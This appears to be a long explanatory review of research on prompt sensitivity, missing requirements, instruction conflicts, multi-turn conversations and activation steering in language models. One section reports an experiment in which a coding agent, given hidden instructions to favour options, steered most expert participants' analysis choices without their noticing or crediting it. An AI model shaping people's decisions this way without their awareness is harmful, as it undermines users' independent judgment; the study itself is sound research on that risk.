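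A more direct test copied the hidden state from the model's run on one wording into its run on the other. In Qwen 1.5 4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between wordings by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about two. All 11 models showed the same pattern. Part of the reduction comes from the method itself, since copying one run's state into another is bound to make the runs more alike.

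Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to the way a misspelt word breaks up into different tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the original ones. This fits the earlier finding that Claude Opus 4.5 lost more accuracy from typing errors than from paraphrases.

They also found that the template usually influenced the logits more than the question did. But some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others don't, so part of this influence may come from the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described.

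### The same answer from a different calculation

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that the final answer hides. They masked words in a question and recorded a score *v*, which rises with the probability of the correct answer. For two words *a* and *b*, the interaction is

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(only *a*) − *v*(only *b*) + *v*(neither)

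This is the effect the words have together beyond the effect each has alone. For example, in "He is a green hand", only the pair "green hand" means a beginner.

In one test question, the model had to identify which animal does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two.

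Across 50 open-weight models, sensitivity by this measure was lower in larger models of the same series and in models trained to follow instructions. Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced it considerably. These factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words and had little effect on interactions among many. The way interactions are calculated may explain some of this difference. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 scores with alternating signs, so small changes in the scores can add up. Nearly all of those scores also come from sentences with words missing, which users rarely send.

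### Prompts that share a format

Aissi, Romac and colleagues trained small models to do household tasks in a text-based game (*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, 2024). They described each situation in four formats: a list, the same list in another order, text with tags around each part, and ordinary prose. They compared the models' hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

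The models' hidden states grouped prompts by shared words and layout more than by shared meaning. Prompts that described different situations in the same format had a similarity of at least 0.99, while prompts that described the same situation in different formats scored only 0.38 to 0.55, depending on the model. Training on one format did not change this grouping. After that training, two of the models succeeded in more than 90% of games in that format, but their success fell by about 30% in another.

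The models had still retained the meaning, though. To win those games, they had to distinguish situations whose hidden states were 99% similar, so the small remaining differences must have contained the information they needed. But what they learned to do with those differences transferred poorly to another format.

### Prompts as cues to a task

A different explanation is that a prompt cues the model to perform a particular task, and some wordings are weaker cues than others. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found attention heads whose output, when translated into the nearest words in the vocabulary, describes the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", one of these task heads gives "cities", while other heads give the answer, "Tokyo". In Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of the task heads were the same whether the prompt contained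 an instruction or worked examples.

Accuracy on one set of antonym questions varied fourfold between prompts. Across the tasks, failed prompts tended to activate the task heads more weakly. When the researchers copied in the heads' average activations from successful prompts and amplified them, some failed prompts began to work. In a coding test, amplifying the "Python" heads made a model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but amplifying them too much made it repeat "Python Python".

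A prompt can also cue the wrong task. The researchers gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" and wanted the maker of the last product, Dodge. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, and the model answered with a country, "America". The prompt is ambiguous, and a person might have made the same mistake.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) used another method and found that instructions and examples work through components that only partly overlap. Both results can be true, because the two methods pick out different heads. Yang and colleagues' task heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Their tasks all have short names, such as "antonym", and it is unclear whether an instruction like "Be patient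 with upset customers" has a comparable head.

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to behaviour. They describe a prompt as setting the criteria for a judgement, making some of the evidence more prominent, and determining what kind of problem the input poses. They asked models to compare the same two sentences using prompts that stressed either agreement or contradiction. These prompts differ in meaning, so a change in the answers is as much a sign of successful steering as of instability.

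### Conflicting updates during training

If equivalent wordings lead to different calculations, a developer can try training the model on many wordings at once. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026), compares several ways of doing this. Sadrieh trained two Llama and two Qwen models on 48 datasets, using several human-written phrasings for each dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets with new tasks.

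Sadrieh first tested whether some phrasings are better than others overall, by comparing two gaps. The first is the gap between a question's best and worst scores over all phrasings, averaged over the questions. The second is the gap between the highest and lowest average scores of any phrasing. If phrasing A works only on question 1 and phrasing B only on question 2, the first gap is 1 and the second is 0, so the whole difference depends on which phrasing is paired with which question. On average over the four models, such pairings accounted for 54% of the first gap. Picking the phrasing with the best average therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved. The figure doesn't prove that each question has a wording that suits it, because answers that flipped at random would also produce a high percentage.

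During training, each phrasing of an example produces its own gradient, and the software normally averages them before it changes the weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two of the five phrasings had gradients of opposite sign for 57% of the weights, compared with the 94% expected if the signs were random. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size. The phrasings mostly agreed, and they disagreed most in the early layers, which are closest to the words.

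Sadrieh adapted two methods for merging separately trained models, TIES and DARE, to reduce this cancellation. Suppose three phrasings give one weight gradients of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5. Ordinary training averages them to about 0.17. Prompt-TIES first sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each phrasing's gradient to zero. If none of these three values is zeroed, their sum is positive, so it averages only the positive values. The result is 0.5, three times the ordinary average.

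Prompt-DARE instead drops each entry with a 20% probability and divides the rest by 0.8 to make up for the loss. The other steps are the same. If 0.6 is dropped, the remaining values become 0.5 and −0.625. Their sum is negative, so the result is −0.625 and the weight moves in the opposite direction.

The table compares these methods with others. The first number in each cell is the average score out of 100, based on overlap with the reference answer. The second is the variance of a question's score across phrasings, where lower is better. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly under at least one phrasing.

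| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| Several phrasings, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |
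| Consistency penalty | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| Aligned representations | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |

On the two small models, merging cut the variance to roughly half that of shuffled training. The average score fell by two to four points on Llama and by less than one on Qwen. On the 8B models, merging brought little or no benefit, and Qwen 3 8B lost about five points. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, the method used to train both larger models, because LoRA updates may not line up weight by weight. But the small models had full fine-tuning, so size could equally be the reason. Merging also needs more memory because it keeps a separate gradient for each phrasing.

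Some of the gain may come from how Sadrieh measures variance. In a hand check of six difficult questions, the model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to four of them under every phrasing, but one of those answers was wrong. The calculation leaves out questions the model always gets wrong, so the variance can improve even when the model has got worse.

### Paraphrases, penalties and aligned representations

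The simplest remedy, training on several phrasings in random order, gave the best average score on three of the four models. Each added phrasing helped less than the one before. Choosing a single good phrasing did not work as well. The best phrasing for the small Llama model was also the best for the small Qwen model on only about 30% of the datasets.

A consistency penalty adds to the training error whenever the model gives different probabilities under different phrasings. It produced the lowest variance on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on one phrasing. Sadrieh found that with the penalty, the Llama models learned to respond consistently across the phrasings used in training, but not across those of new tasks.

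The last method pulls together the hidden states of equivalent prompts and pushes apart those of different examples. In Aissi and colleagues' smallest model, it raised the similarity between formats from 0.38 to 0.81. The model's success rate in a format it had not been trained on was 92%, compared with 77% after ordinary training on all four formats. But the new format described the same game, while Sadrieh tested models on new tasks.

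In Sadrieh's version, training aligned the hidden states at the end of the correct answer, but little of that alignment was present at the end of the prompt, where the model starts answering. When Sadrieh applied the alignment there instead, the hidden states became more similar as intended, but Llama's score hardly changed, Qwen's fell by 4.4 points, and neither model became less sensitive to wording. Similar hidden states may therefore accompany stable answers without causing them.

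### Remedies for people who have only the prompt

Users who can't train a model can still correct for some of its biases. In contextual calibration, one of the methods Sadrieh reviews, a user replaces the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each answer. Suppose it gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3. If it then gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4 for a real question, dividing each by its earlier value and rescaling them to sum to 1 yields about 0.39 and 0.61, so the corrected answer is "no". The method works only if the provider returns probabilities, and the user has to repeat the measurement for each new prompt.

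Asking a question in several wordings and combining the answers needs only the text of the prompts and answers. If a shop's model applies the refund rule correctly 80% of the time under each of three wordings, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Voting suits the pattern Sadrieh found, in which different phrasings fail on different questions. But it triples the number of runs and can't correct an error that all three wordings produce. If none of them specifies whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery, all three may lead to the same wrong guess.

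Adding a worked example or using the more explicit wording that Xie and colleagues recommend takes less computation, since the model still runs only once. Developers can also use software to search for a better prompt. None of these remedies changes the model, so its sensitivity returns when someone sends a plain prompt.

### What small models can show about large ones

Experiments on small open-weight models can show that a mechanism exists in a transformer and that changing it changes the output. Leading closed models are probably transformers too, so they may well contain something like task heads. The percentages are much less likely to hold for them, because the 57% comes from a model with about a billion weights and the 73% from one with eight billion.

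Even the effect of size is uncertain. Qin and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion weights, were less sensitive to wording, and Sadrieh's 8-billion-weight models varied much less than the small ones. But in Cao and colleagues' earlier experiment, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 varied slightly more between wordings than the 7-billion-weight version. Qin and colleagues also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were more sensitive. Developers of closed models often don't disclose whether theirs work this way. Leading models have also had far more training than Sadrieh's, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They still lose accuracy when the wording changes, but outsiders can't check whether the cause is the same.

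The developer of a closed model could use any of these training methods, and customers might not know. If the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, customers can include several phrasings of each example in their training data. They can't merge gradients or add a penalty unless the service lets them change the training procedure.

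## Experiments with incomplete, crowded and spread-out instructions

Even a model that responded the same way to every paraphrase of a prompt would have to guess at whatever the prompt leaves out. This is a bigger problem for companies than for people who chat with a model. Someone planning a holiday can read the answer and ask for changes, while a travel company's prompt has to work for thousands of customers whose questions the company hasn't seen.

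### A trip adviser with half its instructions missing

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how models handle requirements that a prompt omits. Their main example is a trip adviser prompted to give personalised recommendations in a friendly tone, clarify ambiguous preferences and not make bookings. The prompt doesn't mention weather or visas, so a customer who asks for a week in China in July may get an attractive itinerary with nothing about summer storms or entry rules.

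The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: advising travellers, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from prompts that companies and developers had published. GPT-4o generated others by listing ways an application might fail or by looking for faults in other models' answers. Three people then marked the requirements they thought important, and the researchers kept any that at least one person had marked. Because one person's choice was enough, the 60 requirements probably include some that many developers would not mind leaving unspecified.

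Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of a task's twenty requirements and omitted the rest. The selection rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. A short program or an LLM judge checked each answer against the requirements, including the omitted ones. On a sample, people agreed with the judge 95.6% of the time.

Omitting a requirement lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. The three models tested were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time anyway. If omission made no difference in those cases, the average drop in the rest must have been about 38 points.

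When prompts omitted requirements, models were best at guessing the ones about format, such as starting with a short summary. They met 70.7% of these almost every time, probably because developers train models to write that way for everyone. They met 22.9% of conditional requirements almost every time. Conditional requirements apply only in certain situations, as when a user planning a trip abroad needs a visa reminder.

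Conditional requirements are also the ones a developer is most likely to overlook. Suppose one customer in fifty asks about a country with unusual entry rules. A developer who reads 20 sample answers has a two-in-three chance of seeing no such case (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and in that event will conclude that the prompt works.

Models met 65.2% of the requirements from real developers' prompts without any instruction, so developers apparently ask for many things a model would do anyway. Stating those requirements may still be a useful safeguard, because models met omitted requirements less consistently. Their performance on these varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than double that for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues allowed for requirements that conflict with each other, the contrast grew, with 7.9 points for omitted requirements and 0.8 for stated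 ones. Whether the adviser mentions visas can therefore depend on what the prompt says about something else.

### What happens when the model changes

An unchanged prompt can produce different behaviour when the model's developer releases a new version. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most requirements held steady or improved from one version to another, but 22.9% of the comparisons showed a decline. Of the requirements omitted from the prompt, 5.9% fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the share among stated ones. At that rate, if a trip adviser's prompt omitted ten requirements, one of them would fall that far about every other update.

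Even a small update could make a model less likely to meet requirements that the prompt left out. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text, and 14% less likely to mention customer support, when the prompt asked for neither.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers improve their models. Each new version tends to follow instructions better, which helps preserve the behavior a prompt asks for, but the developer may change the defaults deliberately or as a side effect of other training. The models in this experiment are now old, and the 5.9% may not hold for newer ones. But the explanation doesn't depend on how capable a model is, so a much better model could still stop giving visa reminders after an update.

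### The cost of writing everything down

A longer prompt can supply missing requirements, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met requirements less often when given many at once. The researchers tested both models with prompts containing 1, 5, 10 or 19 of the 20 requirements. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 79.7%.

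Even with those averages, many answers could miss at least one requirement. If failures were independent, an 85% chance of meeting each of 19 requirements would give a fully correct answer less than 5% of the time (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046). At 98.7%, the figure would be 78%. Real failures probably cluster in the same difficult answers, so the true share of fully correct answers would be somewhat higher.

Some requirements conflicted with each other. For example, making a product description easy to skim may break other rules about its format. The models also failed to meet requirements that didn't obviously conflict with any others. In the crowded prompts, Llama's success at mentioning available transport fell by 63.9 points, and GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3.

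The number of instructions predicts average performance fairly well. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that a statistical model whose only input was the instruction count predicted performance with an error of about 10%, even for combinations of instructions it had not seen. This helps a developer decide how many instructions a prompt can contain before quality suffers, but it doesn't predict which instruction the AI system will fail to follow.

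In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested far more instructions at once with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. Given all 500, the best model included 68% of them, leaving out about 160. Models also favoured instructions that came earlier in the list. Including one word is trivial, so the difficulty came almost entirely from the number of words. But few companies need 500 compulsory words in a report, and software could easily find the missing ones and prompt the model to add them. The models also date from the first half of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how many instructions a model released in late 2026 can follow.

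Yang and colleagues got better results by choosing which requirements to omit than by listing them all. Their software tried several combinations of requirements on Llama 3.3, checked the answers against all 20 requirements, and kept the best combination. The chosen prompts left out about half of the requirements and used 41% to 45% fewer tokens than the full list, yet average accuracy rose by 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where accuracy rose from 83.5% to 92.2%. The trip adviser gained only 0.7 points, well within the variation between prompts, though its prompt shrank from 299 tokens to 170.

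A second program repeatedly rewrote the prompt, using the score on each requirement as feedback. It raised accuracy by 5.8 points on average, partly by grouping related requirements. OpenAI's general-purpose prompt improver, which had no such feedback, expanded the trip adviser's prompt to 1,233 tokens and left its accuracy at about 80%.

Both of the successful methods need an automatic check for every requirement, so they can't help with a requirement nobody has thought of. Dropping the visa reminder because today's model gives it by default makes the prompt easier to follow, but it also makes the reminder an unstated requirement, the kind that a model update is most likely to break. A company that omits requirements on purpose therefore has to keep checking that the model meets them.

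### Contradictory instructions

Sometimes two parties give conflicting instructions. Suppose a travel company's prompt forbids bookings, and a customer writes, "Book me the second hotel." The company expects its rule to take priority. In conventional software, a permission check would block the booking, but in a language model only training gives the company's rule priority.

OpenAI researchers described such training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They trained a model on examples of conflicting instructions so that it would put a system prompt above a user's message, and a user's message above text from a web page or a tool. On IHEval, a 2025 benchmark of such conflicts, the best open-weight model still resolved only 48% correctly.

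Geng and colleagues tested simpler conflicts in *Control Illusion* (2025), in which the system prompt and the user made incompatible demands about the form of the answer. Models often followed one kind of demand over another, whoever made it, so a single test can be misleading. If the system prompt asks for a short answer, the user asks for a long one, and the model writes a short one, the model appears to give the system prompt priority. A researcher has to swap the two demands and run the test again, because a model that still writes a short answer was following a tendency toward short answers both times.

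All of these results predate the models of 2026, so they don't show how often a current assistant would make the booking. Also, obeying the system prompt isn't always what its author wants. A company that writes "Answer in English" may be happy for the model to answer in French when a customer asks for it. The company knows which instruction should take priority but left that out of the prompt.

### One task in several messages

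Customers also reveal what they want gradually. They ask about China, then mention a small child, then the budget. A conversation lets users fill gaps in their instructions as they notice them, but *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that models did much worse when they received a task this way than when they received it all at once.

One of their tasks is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because eight melt each hour and the pile grows by 12. The researchers split the problem into five messages. The first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The later ones mention Jay's sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. A model that answers before the last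 message will probably say three hours, and must then abandon that answer.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It was given the whole problem and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The exchange ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Tested models could therefore make several attempts when the task was spread across messages, but only one when they received it whole.

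Splitting a problem into pieces also changes its wording, which could affect the result. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list. They ran 600 tasks of six kinds, ten times in each form, on 15 models. The models scored 95.1% as high on the list version as on the original, but only 61% as high on the spread-out version, so rewording can explain only a small part of the drop.

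The table gives the scores of two of the strongest models in the experiment. The last two rows use different scoring methods from the others, so a low score there doesn't mean that most answers failed.

| Task | GPT-4.1, whole | GPT-4.1, list | GPT-4.1, spread out | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole | Gemini 2.5 Pro, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
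| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

Stronger models lost about as large a share of their performance as weaker ones. Two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, did no better than the rest. Another test on 31 tasks suggested that the number of messages hardly matters once a task is split. GPT-4o and its smaller version became much less reliable even when a task arrived in only two parts.

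### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues divide the drop into two parts. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores for each task, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading out the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that the models mostly kept their ability but performed much less consistently.

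These measures overstate how well ability holds up. On a problem scored as pass or fail, a model might succeed in all ten runs when it gets the problem whole but in only four when the problem is spread out. Its average score would fall from 100 to 40 and its unreliability would rise from 0 to 100, but its aptitude would stay at 100 because aptitude is the 90th percentile score. Aptitude would still be 100 if only two runs succeeded. The 16% figure shows that models could usually still find the right answer in some of their attempts, but that doesn't help a user who has only one conversation and can't tell whether it went well.

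Making the sampling less random did not help much either when the task was spread out. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability only from 41.0 points to 31.8, compared with a drop from 17.8 to 2.8 when the whole task was in one message. Unreliability stayed around 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A slightly different first reply can change the rest of the conversation.

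Models went wrong largely because they answered too early. They filled gaps in the instructions with assumptions, wrote a full solution, and kept building on it even after the user supplied the missing facts. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer than the others', which may be why reasoning didn't help.

In another test that supports this explanation, the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating every piece of the task in one message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6. The model averaged 90.9 when it received the same information in a single message with no conversation before it. Since the last message contained everything the model needed, the remaining 14-point gap must come from the conversation that preceded it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026)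 reports a more direct test on maths problems, in which performance partly recovered when the researchers deleted the model's earlier replies and kept the user's messages. A user can also remove the earlier replies by collecting all the details and starting a new conversation.

Newer models have improved a little. Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions and found a smaller effect. A score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.230 to 0.190, or 17%, when the question arrived in pieces. Letting the models look up documents raised the scores but did not close the gap.

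It is uncertain how large the loss is for real users. Laban and colleagues expect it to be larger than in their experiment, because real users wander off the subject and may never supply a missing detail. But few people divide a request into the smallest possible pieces, and a real user can object to a premature answer. The problem also seems partly fixable. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists follow-up studies that reduced the loss by using reinforcement learning, resetting the conversation at suitable moments, or adding a step that works out what the user intends.

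### Noticing a gap and asking about it

A model would avoid most of this trouble if it asked about melting snowballs before calculating. To do so, it has to detect that information is missing and then decide that it is worth asking about.

Early tests focused on whether models notice ambiguous or underspecified language. In 2023 Alisa Liu and colleagues published AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples in which an ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from another. They asked GPT-4 to write out the different readings. Human judges accepted only 32% of its attempts, compared with 90% of the readings in the dataset. A year later, Wildenburg and colleagues tested models on DUST, a collection of underspecified sentences. The newer models could identify such sentences reasonably well when asked to, but showed little sign of uncertainty when they had to interpret them. So a model may be able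 to recognise missing information when asked about it, and still fill it in without comment during a task.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a similar split among coding agents, which are models that read and change software over many steps. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), they gave agents programming tasks with important details missing and let them question a simulated user. The agents' main weakness was deciding when to ask, because they had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. Those that did ask obtained useful information and solved noticeably more tasks.

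That decision depends on the consequences of asking and of guessing wrong, which a model can't easily estimate. If a question takes the user ten seconds to answer and a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, asking saves time on average when more than one guess in sixty would be wrong. For an agent that is about to delete files, the threshold should be much lower. A trip adviser choosing between two similar museums may do better to pick one and let the customer object. Customers would soon leave an adviser that asked about all 20 of Yang and colleagues' requirements before suggesting a hotel.

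A general instruction to ask questions doesn't ensure that a model will ask them. The trip adviser's prompt tells the model to ask about interests and to clarify ambiguous preferences. Yet in Yang and colleagues' illustration, a customer requests a seven-day trip to China and the reply opens with a finished itinerary. The customer gave very little detail but said nothing ambiguous, and a model can reasonably take that as permission to choose.

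### Who decides what the instruction leaves open

Instructions sometimes leave out a choice that has no correct answer, so neither a test nor a clarifying question about the facts can settle it. Two competent analysts, for example, may measure the same outcome in different but defensible ways. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on who makes such choices when an expert works with an AI agent.

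The 50 participants were professionals with experience in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate the effects of a policy or treatment. They spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate the effect of an advisory programme for farmers and recommend whether to extend or end it.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions they had to make along the way. They could measure success as yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for differences between farms directly or compare how each group changed over time. They could assess all of the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the programme, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

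A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that a hidden system prompt assigned the agent its side and told it to argue honestly. The agent could not falsify data and was supposed to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that the expert participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. The experts' own opinions can't explain this difference, because a coin flip decided which side the agent took.

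In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before participants had taken a position, according to KIberblick, so most had probably not formed an opinion yet. In 39% they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This suggests that the agent mostly supplied an opinion where participants had none and seldom had to change their minds. But when participants had already chosen a side and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched.

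The effect on the final recommendation is less clear. A separate coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favored, and this shifted participants' choices by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. The four earlier coin flips mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An expert could therefore make the final decision independently and still base it on choices that the agent had influenced.

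Afterwards, 52% of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences. A manager who reads such a report therefore can't tell which choices the expert actually considered. The choices weren't necessarily bad, since every option was defensible and some participants may have found the arguments convincing.

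The experiment covered one task with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that little was at stake and that the choices had little to do with values. Lasser suspects people are harder to influence when a task matters more to them, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

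The agent in the experiment had orders to take sides, which ordinary agents usually don't. But it was hardly neutral without them. When the researchers assigned it no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So if a developer leaves these choices out of a prompt, the model, rather than the expert, will probably make most of them by default, and in the same way for every analyst who uses it. If the next version has a different default, as happened with several of Yang and colleagues' requirements, all of those analysts could change their methods at once without anyone deciding to.

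The participants could have made more of the decisions themselves by writing down their own preference before consulting the agent, or by asking it for the best case for each option. Turner suggests adding a standing instruction to the file a coding agent reads when it starts work, telling it to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise. That would at least make the gap visible, but the agent might overlook the instruction when the prompt contains many others.

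## Trials that compare prompts with changes inside the model

Adding instructions to a prompt makes a model more likely to overlook some of them. A developer with access to the weights can try to change the model instead. Activation steering looks especially promising because the developer can adjust its strength numerically in small steps, which an English instruction doesn't allow. Since 2025, several groups have compared prompts, steering and fine-tuning on the same tasks to test whether changes inside a model give better control.

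### How steering and low-rank fine-tuning work

A developer who wants a model to bring baseball into its answers can add a steering vector **v** to the activation **h** at one layer while the model writes. The new activation is **h**′ = **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength of the change. The vector **v** is the average activation on texts about baseball minus the average on other texts.

If activations had only two entries, the baseball texts might give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the other texts (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so their difference is **v** = (3, 0). Researchers often scale the vector to length one, here (1, 0). Adding it at a strength of α = 2 changes an activation of (0, 4) to (2, 4) and one of (5, 1) to (7, 1). Each token gets the same push, however much it already has to do with baseball.

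LoRA, the low-rank form of fine-tuning, adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a weight matrix *W*. For an input **x**, the layer's output becomes

(*W* + *BA*)**x** = *W***x** + *B*(*A***x**)

*B* usually starts out as all zeros, so at first the model behaves as before. Training then adjusts both matrices to make a set of example answers more likely. In the smallest version, *A* is a single row **a** and *B* is a single column **b**, so the added term is (**a** · **x**)**b**. The direction **b** is the same for every token, but the amount added depends on the token. With **a** = (1, 0), an input of (0, 5) adds nothing and an input of (2, 1) adds 2**b**. LoRA can therefore change some tokens and not others, which a fixed steering vector can't do.

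### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways of making a model express a given concept. It tested two open-weight models, the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts in each of four test settings. For the prompts, another language model turned each concept into an instruction that went before the user's request. The other methods had 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that contained it.

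An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for responding to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer that is only about baseball and ignores the question scores 0, so a method can't score well by pushing the model toward the topic as hard as possible. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test requests and measured the best one on the other half.

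| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Trained low-rank change to activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The prompt barely outperformed the best of the trained methods on the small model. Its lead was wider on the larger model, probably because that model follows instructions better. LoRA did no better on the larger model than on the small one. The comparison favours prompts in one respect, because Gemma's developer had already trained it extensively to follow them, whereas LoRA had 72 examples per concept to learn from.

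Access to the model's internals was more useful for detecting concepts than for producing them. A difference of means distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it slightly better than a prompted LLM judge did, scoring 0.942 against the judge's 0.929 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the vector that worked well for detecting baseball worked poorly for making the model write about it.

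The method at the bottom of the table uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, which researchers then label by what each seems to respond to. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend the method. They suspected that many labels were wrong, so they matched features to the tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On topics from several forums, the scores came close to the earlier LoRA score. Prompts still scored higher, and they also did better than before, which suggests that some of these topics were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of "controlled damage" that suits research better than products.

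### From a general trait to a particular word

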